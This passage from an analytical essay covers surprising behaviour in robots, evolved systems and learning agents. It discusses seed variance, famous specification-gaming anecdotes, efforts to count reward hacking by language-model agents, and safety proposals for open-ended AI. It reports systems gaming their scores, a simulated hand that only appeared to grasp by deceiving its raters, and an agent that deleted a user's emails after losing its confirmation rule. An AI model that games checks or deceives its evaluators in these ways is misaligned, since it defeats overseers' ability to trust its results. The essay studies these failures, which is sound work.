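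Baker and colleagues designed a variant to encourage larger forts, in which three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers. They expected the hiders to enclose as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers call this "completely surprising", though it is easy to understand in hindsight, because two seekers take up much less room than 50 pellets.

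This surprising behaviour was also reproducible. The game penalised hiders for going too near the walls, and when the researchers changed or removed this penalty, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, with small variations. Without the penalty, they learned to do this in half the time, and one hider stayed inside the trap.

### How often the sequence recurs

For the main game, Baker and colleagues plot three training runs with different seeds, along with their average, and mark the six stages. If the sequence appears in all three runs, its true frequency could still be as low as 37 percent, because at that rate all three would show it about 5 percent of the time (0.37³). Three runs are therefore too few to show that nearly every run would follow the sequence, though they are enough to show that it was not a single accident.

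The researchers also varied the set-up. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single agent and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied, and only two when each team had a single agent. In some of these simpler games, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields and never built forts.

The scale of training also affected which strategies appeared. The program updated the agents after collecting a large batch of experience, by default 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents learned nearly as well per game played. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached stage 4 within the number of games the team allotted. A laboratory with less computing power might therefore have concluded that the game did not lead to ramp defence, let alone box surfing.

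In another variant, hiders could eat a food pellet, and a new one then appeared somewhere in a central square. When the square's side was a fifth of the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When it was a sixth, they learned this with a third of the experience. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A designer who knew only the first two results might well have predicted that the hiders would still learn to build a fort around the larger square, but more slowly.

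The researchers also tried replacing competition with curiosity, a simple form of intrinsic motivation in which agents were rewarded for reaching states they had rarely visited. The agents moved boxes a lot when only box positions counted as states. When everything they could observe counted, they moved boxes much less and with little apparent direction. Designers of curious agents therefore have to decide in advance what is worth exploring, whereas competition made boxes useful without such a decision.

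Later papers have reproduced part of the sequence in a simpler arena with one enclosed room. Baker and colleagues observed the first four stages there. Agents could not lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders pulled it into their room. *AutoDIME* (2022) also shows four phases, from a single seed, and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) lists four stages that include fort building and ramp use. These results suggest that the early stages follow fairly reliably from the rules. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) criticizes reinforcement learning papers for often omitting details needed to reproduce them, such as gravity and collision settings.

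*AgentGarten* (2026) uses the same hide-and-seek game, but with one hider and one seeker that see only first-person images and start with general knowledge instead of none. They also built shelters and used ramps, without tens of millions of practice games. But their general knowledge may include descriptions of the 2019 experiment, so this result is weaker evidence that the rules alone lead to these strategies.

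Baker and colleagues write that the game's space of strategies is limited and that agents will probably not get beyond the six stages without changes to the environment. They do not claim that the game is open-ended.

### How much results vary between seeds

Researchers had good reason to worry about small numbers of training runs even before the hide-and-seek experiments. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the first prominent warning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016.

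There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some divisions will look more lopsided than others. The experiment therefore shows that an average over five runs can mislead, but not how often it does. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only their best few runs, which hides the failures.

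*GzDRL* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed more cleanly. It trained a controller for a simulated hovering task five times with one seed and five times with different seeds, keeping the hardware, settings and environment seed the same. The learning curves were identical across the same-seed runs but varied widely across the others, so the variation came from the random choices in the learning program.

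Many current robot policies learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, and their results sometimes vary much less between training runs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies for twelve simulated tasks with four different vision components, using three seeds for each. Success rates for the most variable component ranged from 28.2 to 32.3 percent. The other three varied less, and the four components ranked in the same order with every seed.

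*TAVIS* (2026) reports a larger spread. It trained one policy three times with a camera on the robot's head and three times with a fixed camera. Average success was between 46.7 and 54.6 percent with the head camera and between 23.8 and 38.8 percent with the fixed one. Comparing any single run from each group would have shown that the head camera was better, but the gap could have been as small as 7.9 percentage points or as large as 30.8. Most of the other policies were trained only once because repeating everything would have cost too much.

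The word "seed" can mislead readers about how much of an experiment was repeated. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports three seeds and 6,000 test episodes, but these seeds control the simulator and the policy's random choices during testing and do not start new training runs. The paper states this plainly, but readers of other papers have to check what the seeds control.

### Different scores and different behaviours

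When two robots get different scores, one may be doing the same thing as the other slightly better, or it may be doing something different. It is often impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Henderson and colleagues give the example of Swimmer, a jointed robot in simulated water that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. Its learning curve rises and levels off, as it would if the robot had learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing videos as well as scores.

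Behaviour can also change without a matching change in score. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes to prevent surfing. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often had too little time to lock them all. They tracked the agents' strategies by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) includes a physical low-cost robot arm that was trained twice to pick up a ball, using the same 100 demonstrations but a different random seed each time. One version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The other failed in all 10, and failed in another 10 when retested.

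Both arms moved every time, and both usually missed the ball with their first grasp. But the more successful arm recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other did so in only 2 of 20. If the two arms had been equally good at this, a difference that large would have occurred in only about one in 600 comparisons. The seed therefore seems to have affected whether the arm learned to recover after a miss. Two seeds are too few to tell whether most training runs would produce an arm that recovers.

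### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

The 59 replicates needed to catch a strategy that evolves in 5 percent of populations come from a simple formula, which also applies to training runs. If 5 percent of independent runs produce a robot that does something unusual, such as throwing the ball out of the pen, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This first exceeds 95 percent at n = 59. For other frequencies, replace 0.95 with one minus the frequency.

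| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 299 |

Three to five training runs, the usual number, are enough to find what robots commonly learn, but they will probably miss a behaviour that appears in one run out of twenty. Seeing such a behaviour once is also weak evidence of how common it is. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least twice requires 93 runs.

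Repeating large experiments takes a long time. One hide-and-seek run took 34 hours to reach stage 4, so 59 such runs, one after another on the same computers, would take about twelve weeks, and each would end well before box surfing appeared.

Testing one trained robot repeatedly cannot replace these runs, and the researchers also have to test each of the 59 robots long enough to notice the behaviour.

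### From simulation to hardware

Agents can learn to exploit a simulator's simplified physics, but behaviour of this kind cannot work on a physical robot. If someone built a wheeled seeker and put it on a box, its wheels would turn against the lid and the box would stay where it was, so box surfing would be impossible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts another trick from the same experiment that would also fail, in which hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers couldn't get it back.

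Some tricks learned in simulation could also work on physical robots. In an early version of hide-and-seek without boundaries, the hiders grabbed a movable wall and kept running away behind it. This did not depend on errors in the simulated physics, so robots in a large enough field could do it too.

Physical robots can also behave unexpectedly when their simulated counterparts did not. The imaginary seeker on the box would still have the controller it learned in simulation, so it might spin its wheels in place or tip over, which nobody would have seen in the simulator. Smaller errors in the simulation can have similar effects. In the pushing experiments by Ma and Rodriguez, real surfaces resisted sliding more in some directions than in others. A robot that had practised on uniform simulated floors might push a block past its target and then try to correct from a position it had never encountered.

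Engineers often use domain randomisation to narrow this gap. They vary friction, weights, delays and other properties between simulated episodes so that the robot can't rely on one set of values. This helps only with the properties they vary. If every version of the simulator lets an agent push itself along without touching the ground, randomising friction will not prevent box surfing. Randomising the surroundings can even make more strategies possible, as the random walls did in hide-and-seek.

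The simulator can also be a neural network trained on data to imitate an environment. Dharna and colleagues warn that such a network's blind spots effectively become laws of physics that agents can exploit. Designers may find these blind spots harder to foresee than the movement rule behind box surfing, because nobody wrote them down.

Controllers can transfer well from simulation to physical robots. The evolved controllers that Floreano and colleagues transferred behaved as they had in simulation. To find out which behaviours are lost and which new ones appear after a transfer, researchers would have to run the same controllers in both settings and compare the behaviours as well as the scores.

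### Skills that the demonstrations did not contain

Many recent general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models. Their developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then use recordings of robots to train it to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Since these models learn mostly by imitation, the natural way to test whether a skill is unexpected is to check whether it appears in the recordings.

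Physical Intelligence makes strong claims of this kind about a model it released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never trained on any laundry task, and did so as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot. They also report that it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes such tasks as "never seen in its training data".

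The details narrow these claims. The company says it had no laundry data for that particular robot, so only the combination of task and robot was new. This is still useful, and a designer might not have counted on it, but the model did not invent folding. With the air fryer, a person supplied the order of the steps by coaching the robot through the task with spoken instructions, which the developers could then use to train the model to instruct itself.

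It is also hard to show that something is absent from such a large mixture of data. The training set includes demonstrations on many robots, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models acting on their own, videos of people, and material from the internet. A search of the robot recordings could confirm that no robot had used an air fryer, but it would be much harder to rule out that the model had learned something relevant from a video of a person using one.

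These are a developer's claims about its own product. Other researchers have tested the model's predecessors. *TAVIS* used π0, and both *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* and an entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge used π0.5. Their results do not confirm or refute the claims about π0.7.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge consists of 100 simulated household tasks. People provided 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling the robot remotely. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry of the only independent team to finish in the top ten. Because the team had all the demonstrations, it could check whether a behavior was missing from them more directly than someone who has only a company's announcement.

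In one task, the robot put a tray of bacon on a lower shelf in 7 of 10 instances, although nobody did so in the 199 demonstrations the team compared. The robot was not simply copying a rare habit, because if people had chosen that shelf even 2 percent of the time, the chance of never seeing it in 199 demonstrations would be about 2 percent.

The entry used a learned policy for most tasks. On 14 others, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra operated the robot through software tools after practising on training examples. A departure from the demonstrations is more informative about the learned policy, because it learned by imitating them. Ten attempts cannot show whether a second training run would produce the same preference.

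Larchenko and colleagues also report that the robot tried to recover from mistakes without demonstrations of recovery, but they give no rate for this. The claim is hard to assess because they mention retries when describing how they labelled the demonstrations, so the policy had seen people try again. They also wrote a rule by hand that detects missed grasps. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes their winning entry from the previous year, which also used correction rules written for the challenge. To separate what the policy learned from what the programmers added, someone would have to switch off the rules, remove the retries from the demonstrations, train again and count the recoveries.

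The team also deliberately ruled out some unexpected behaviour. In all 211 million frames of the demonstrations, people had moved the robot's four torso joints only in certain combinations, and the researchers rebuilt the policy's outputs so that it could produce only those combinations. The robot can still make other mistakes, such as putting a tray on the wrong shelf.

Many departures from the demonstrations are probably errors. The learned policy averaged 0.392 across the 100 tasks, where a score of 1 means that it met every goal of every task. The team can save and restore the state of its simulator, so it could use the same restart test as for the curious robots. Restarting just before the robot reached for the lower shelf would show how consistently this controller makes that choice.

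## Reports of surprising results and what they prove

Larchenko and colleagues could compare their robot's odd choice of shelf with 199 demonstrations. Many of the best-known surprises in robotics and artificial evolution have no such data behind them and are accounts of a single result by the people who got it.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered 32 of these stories. They sent a call to mailing lists for researchers who evolve robots, programs and other designs by computer, received 90 submissions and picked a set of "greatest hits". They sorted the stories into four groups:

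- misspecified fitness functions, where the winning design met the score but not the researcher's intention;
- unintended debugging, where it exploited a fault nobody had known about;
- legitimate solutions that the researchers had not considered or had thought impossible;
- convergence with biology, such as the self-copying programs in Tom Ray's Tierra, some of which became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code.

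### Goals met to the letter

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for useful limbs or snake-like movement. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

The score rewarded height because falling over counted as movement. When a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten-second measurement. A tower twice as tall scores twice as high. The remedy was to let each creature settle before the measurement began.

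Peter Krcah built on this work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally he got a tall tower that never moved. If weight is evenly spread, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres raises its centre of gravity to about 14.5 centimetres, which is lower than the centre of gravity of a motionless 30-centimetre tower.

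Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

The falling trick appeared in two laboratories with different software and different goals, which is closer to a replication than most of these reports get. Neither researcher anticipated it, but both could probably have predicted it by looking for the easiest way to get a high score.

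Programs without bodies produce similar results. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order, so the repaired version always returned an empty list.

### Faults in a simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and it scored well if it kept the forces on the aircraft and pilot low. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

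Nobody could find an error in the evolutionary program, which suggested a fault in the simulator. The winning controllers created forces too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero, as a car's five-digit mileage counter does after 99,999, so the simulator treated an enormous force as zero force.

Lehman and colleagues do not mention a repeat of this experiment, but other researchers have had similar problems. When Sims rewarded jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator repeatedly pushed these cells back out, which made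 the robots vibrate across the floor. Box surfing in hide-and-seek also relied on unrealistic physics.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other.

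The task would have been easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't allow one. Each of the circuit's 100 cells reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted about a million. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the resulting circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one was more or less copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

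To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without harming performance. Only 32 had to stay free. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* cites a later analysis that found the timing depended on a subtle analogue property, "possibly" stray capacitance, so the explanation was still incomplete.

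Thompson had dropped the usual design rules to let evolution use the chip's physical behaviour. He was looking for this kind of result, though he could not have predicted which cells it would involve, so the case is closer to Ronald and Sipper's "unsurprising surprise" than to total bewilderment.

The circuit was less fragile than retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions and exploited quirks of one chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. At 43 °C, next to a light bulb, its output was wrong only a small fraction of the time. When he loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, but a different circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored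 perfect performance.

The manufacturer then discontinued the chip, and the bit formats of later chips were secret or encrypted, which delayed attempts to repeat the work for about two decades. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes using a newer chip, which others had decoded, to reproduce an earlier circuit of Thompson's, an oscillator that sends out pulses at a set rate. When the researchers loaded their evolved oscillator onto three more chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. This was much worse than the 7 percent loss Thompson saw when he moved his circuit within one chip. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero.

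*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a tone detector evolved on the same newer type of chip, so evolving one does not depend on Thompson's chip or laboratory. But the second circuit may not use unconnected cells as Thompson's did, and only a test like his can show whether it does.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

Layzell had set out to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

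fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target frequency. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from laboratory computers, and that the waves stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

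Bird and Layzell support this by noting that many of the non-oscillating circuits responded to a hand held nearby, which is a sign of the extremely high input resistance a receiver of this kind needs. Switching off the computers would be a more direct test. They do not say how many circuits became receivers, so their 20 runs give a success rate only for oscillators.

Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to zero volts and stopped working without it. Whitley and colleagues confirmed that evolved circuits can depend heavily on the chip and its temperature, but they did not evolve a radio.

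### Walking without feet

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to a leg, so they first used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits. Their program, MAP-Elites, sorts gaits by the share of time that each foot touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait for each combination. With five levels per foot, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, including one in which no foot ever touches the ground.

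The program found a gait for that place, which the team had thought would stay empty. In this gait, the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

The researchers did not anticipate this outcome, but they had partly specified it by providing for walking without feet. They had overlooked the other parts of the robot that could push against the floor.

Lehman and colleagues give no figure for how often the elbow gait appears when the program is run again. Two other groups saw robots work around a disabled part. In one experiment, researchers locked a gripper shut and expected the arm to do little more than push a box around. Instead, the program made the arm hit the box in a way that forced the fingers open and wedged the box between them. In the other, a change to a simulator accidentally disabled an arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round to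 turn the whole robot, but evolution took five times as long as before.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

A reward can be just as faulty when it comes from people watching the robot. In an experiment OpenAI described in 2017, people chose the better of two short video clips of a simulated robot, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The researchers wanted the robot to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

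The raters were judging a flat image, in which depth is hard to see. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make distances clearer. A second camera view would probably have exposed the hand's behavior too. OpenAI presented the behavior as a single example and did not report how many training runs produced it.

### The Facebook chatbots

At the end of July 2017, news outlets around the world claimed that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), The Register's correction of the story, recounts that an Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency".

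Facebook's researchers were training the chatbots to negotiate. According to Gizmodo, the researchers had given the programs no incentive to keep to ordinary English, so when two chatbots practised with each other, their messages drifted into a kind of shorthand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared it to repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

The researchers ended that conversation and required the programs to write legibly, but not out of alarm. Mike Lewis, another member of the team, explained that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", according to The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK that the system was an experiment, not production software. In a post that Netimperative quotes, Batra objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not "shutting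 down AI". If it were, Batra argued, every researcher who stopped a job on a computer would be doing it.

Batra also pointed out that researchers had spent decades publishing work on agents that invent languages. The Talking Heads experiment is one example. People in the field could therefore have anticipated the drift, even if the programmers overlooked it this time.

Calling the shorthand a language also assumes that the repeated words meant something to the other program. One could test this by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other program's offer changed.

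### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, no matter how many other attempts failed. The elbow gait showed that a robot can walk without using its feet, and Thompson's circuit showed that a circuit can tell tones apart without a clock.

Estimating how often surprises occur requires counting the failures and uneventful runs too. If the researchers who answered Lehman and colleagues' call had run 1,000 experiments between them, 90 submissions would mean a surprise in 9 percent of experiments, but if they had run 100,000, the rate would be less than one in a thousand. Nobody counted the experiments or knows how many surprises went unsubmitted.

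Selective reporting can distort how common and how dramatic surprises appear. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why papers usually leave surprises out: many scientists consider surprise too subjective, the surprising result often gets in the way of the question under study, and journals expect authors to describe the final successful experiment as if it had been the only one. These omissions make surprises look rarer than they are. A call for good stories makes surprises look more dramatic than they are, because dull surprises and unexplained failures make poor stories.

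The stories also rely on people's memories of what they expected. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes results look obvious, and ask readers to make allowances for the original experimenters. But hindsight can also alter the experimenters' memories, and Sims's falling towers were 24 years old when the collection appeared. Thompson is not among its authors, which may be why its account of his circuit is more dramatic than his own. Another story, in which some of the signalling robots hid their light by driving behind the food, comes from a personal communication that includes no count.

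The collection does include a few surprises from replicated experiments, which are more informative. In Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, a complex logical function evolved in about half of the replicate populations, using from 17 to 43 instructions. From this, a researcher could predict roughly how many new populations would evolve the function, but not how any one of them would carry it out.

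Another experiment in the collection resembles the restart test suggested earlier for the curious robots. The researchers evolved digital organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours, then made it take more of the organisms' resources to produce. Most populations soon lost the genes for it. Some kept them, and each of these did so consistently when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. The genes overlapped with others that the organisms needed, so a mutation could hardly remove them without damaging the others. The repeated results are good evidence that a population's earlier history, not luck after the restart, determined the outcome.

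Someone who takes the anecdotes more seriously could reply that the same few types of surprise recur in different laboratories. Falling towers, faulty collisions, disabled parts and accidental patterns in tests each appeared in at least two projects. In one case of an accidental pattern, Kai Olav Ellefsen and his colleagues always presented food and poison alternately, and neural networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. In another, Charles Ofria tested how fast digital organisms replicated so that he could remove any that had become faster. He gave them the same inputs in every test, and they evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared.

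The reply is convincing about causes. A search through thousands of candidates tends to find any easy way to get a high score, whoever wrote the program, so a designer should expect some such exploit in a new experiment. But repeated reports do not show how often exploits occur. The projects were also not fully independent, since Krcah built on Sims's work. Lehman and colleagues devised their four groups after reading the stories, and the groups are so broad that most new stories would fit one of them.

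### Attempts to count

Since 2025, several papers have tried to measure how often programs raise a measured score without achieving what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Most of these papers are about language models.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes simulated robots and uses an automatic detector to analyse 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. The detector's precision was 78.4 percent, so about 22 of every 100 episodes it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 81.7 percent, so it missed about 18 of every 100 real cases of proxy gaming. These errors nearly cancel in the total, because 1,000 flagged episodes would correspond to about 784 / 0.817 = 960 real cases. However, they make the detector's classification of any single episode unreliable.

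The frequency of hacking depended strongly on how the researchers designed the reward, so different environments would give a different total. The 15,247 episodes are not independent replicates, because each training run contains many episodes.

*EvilGenie* (2025) measures how often language models reward hack on programming problems. All three commercial agents it examined did so at least sometimes, and far more often on ambiguous problems. There were 145 unambiguous problems and only 9 ambiguous ones, so a single problem changes a model's rate on the ambiguous set by about 11 percentage points. The paper found no significant overall trend over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

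*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer from such rates that hacking becomes more or less common as models grow. It recommends that a report state what counts as one case, how many independent runs there were, whether the system could inspect its tests, what rule defines an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Few of the older reports would meet this standard. Bird and Layzell give the number of runs but not the number of radios. Krcah closed a loophole by replacing the score, but the new score had another loophole.

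The hardest part is often judging whether a program has cheated, and researchers commonly ask a language model to decide by reading the program's reasoning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead builds a known loophole into each task, so that an automatic check can establish whether a model used it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the approach to coding and command-line tasks. Both can produce reliable counts, but only for loopholes the designers planted, so neither would have counted Feldt's overflow, which nobody knew was there.

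## Consequences for testing, safety and responsibility

Feldt's controller exploited a fault that nobody knew about, but it only endangered simulated aircraft. A robot that keeps learning in a home or a factory could hurt someone in an equally unexpected way. Its makers have to choose safety measures before anyone knows what it will learn, and if it does hurt someone, other people have to decide who is responsible.

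### From novelty to risk

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on the safety of open-ended AI has to come before its deployment. They mainly have software agents built on language models in mind, but they list robotics among the high-stakes uses that may need tighter limits on exploration. Their main argument has four steps:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing behaviour that its observer cannot predict from what the system has done so far.
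2. People choose safety measures to deal with behaviour they have seen or can predict.
3. The measures may therefore fail to cover what the system does later.
4. Some of the later behaviour may be harmful, so a single safety check before release is not enough.

Step 1 is true by definition, because Sheth and colleagues adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which is based on prediction. Step 1 is less certain for actual robots, which may run out of new behaviour.

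To make the rest more precise, Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future behaviour A as

R_t(A) = E[ h(A) | M_t ]

Here h(A) is the harm A does, M_t is the observer's predictive model at time t, and E is the average over what the observer thinks may happen. A behaviour is acceptable if its risk is at most ε. A safety certificate issued at time t fails if one future behaviour is acceptable but a later one is not.

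Suppose an inspector watches the shoebox robot for an hour and accepts an expected damage of up to 5 euros per hour. The inspector expects 1 euro of damage in the second hour and 30 euros in the tenth, so a certificate based on the second hour would not be valid for the tenth. An inspector who wrongly expected 1 euro of damage in every hour would be worse off, since they would not foresee the increase. The formula doesn't cover that case, because it calculates both risks from what the observer believes at time t.

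Step 4 is the weakest, because new behaviour need not be harmful. A robot that played ever stranger tunes on its bell would become harder to predict but no more dangerous. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that alignment, the agreement of a system's behaviour with human values, will fail. The argument therefore shows only that a certificate can go out of date.

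Their examples of actual failures involve software agents that are not fully open-ended. In one, an agent's working memory filled up, its software discarded an instruction to ask first, and the agent began deleting a user's emails. The user did not anticipate this, but an engineer could probably have predicted it by checking what the software kept when the memory was full.

### Control against creativity

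*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces the problem to designers' indirect influence on an open-ended system. The designer has an ideal objective, such as a robot that learns useful skills without breaking anything, but the program contains only explicit incentives, such as a reward for learning progress, that the designer hopes will achieve it. If the process produces agents that learn, those agents may also acquire incentives of their own.

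Their main example is biological evolution, whose explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved hunger as a means to that end. Hunger helped people survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. A robot's learned habits could likewise stop making sense when its surroundings change.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. Tight control might prevent the discoveries that make an open-ended system worth building, while too little might allow dangerous ones. Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did serious damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

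Ecoffet and colleagues mostly propose ways to find out how controllable these systems are:

- Run a system for a while, then split the run into copies with different random seeds and see how far they diverge. This is the restart test suggested earlier for the curious robots.
- Vary the incentives and surroundings widely to find settings that reliably steer the outcome.
- Try to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.
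- Train robots in a rough simulator and test them in a more accurate one, as a cheap substitute for the physical world.

They also want tools that automatically analyse unfamiliar controllers, and they suggest that people could help select what a system keeps. But they say they can make few confident recommendations.

Sheth and colleagues focus on controlling a system while it runs. They suggest that lightweight automatic monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. They also want designers to keep exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, limit how much each output can differ from the last, and repeat safety tests as the system changes. They ask governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

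The limits on distance and change have weaknesses. A movement very close to a safe one can still do damage, for example if the gripper reaches two centimetres further and catches a lamp cord. Small permitted changes also add up. A robot allowed to increase its speed by 1 percent a day can nearly triple it in 110 days. Designers therefore need to limit the total change as well as each step.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This is too strong, because soft padding on the shoebox robot would make its collisions less harmful without obviously reducing how quickly it learns or how many new things it does. The trade-off is more plausible once designers have made all the easy improvements of this kind. Neither paper reports an experiment that tests its proposals on a robot.

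### Limits that hold whatever the robot does

One possible objection to the four-step argument is that safety does not require prediction. The expected harm of a behaviour cannot exceed the greatest harm the robot can do. If no behaviour available to the robot can do more harm than ε, the risk always stays within the limit, however badly the observer predicts.

If the shoebox robot weighed 2 kilograms and moved from its pen to a family's kitchen, a circuit between its controller and its motors could cap its speed at 0.3 metres per second. Its kinetic energy would then be at most ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.09 joules, about as much as a 100-gram apple has after falling 9 centimetres. At 1.5 metres per second, it would have 25 times as much. The cap works whether the robot is chasing a ball or doing something that nobody has thought of.

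The makers could add other limits of the same kind.

| Limit | Hazard it covers | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 0.3 metres per second | Hard collisions | Someone trips over the robot in the dark |
| Gripper force of 5 newtons | Crushed fingers | The robot drags a tea towel against a heater |
| Barrier across the kitchen door | Falls down the stairs | Accidents inside the kitchen |
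| A list of permitted actions | Any single action off the list | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
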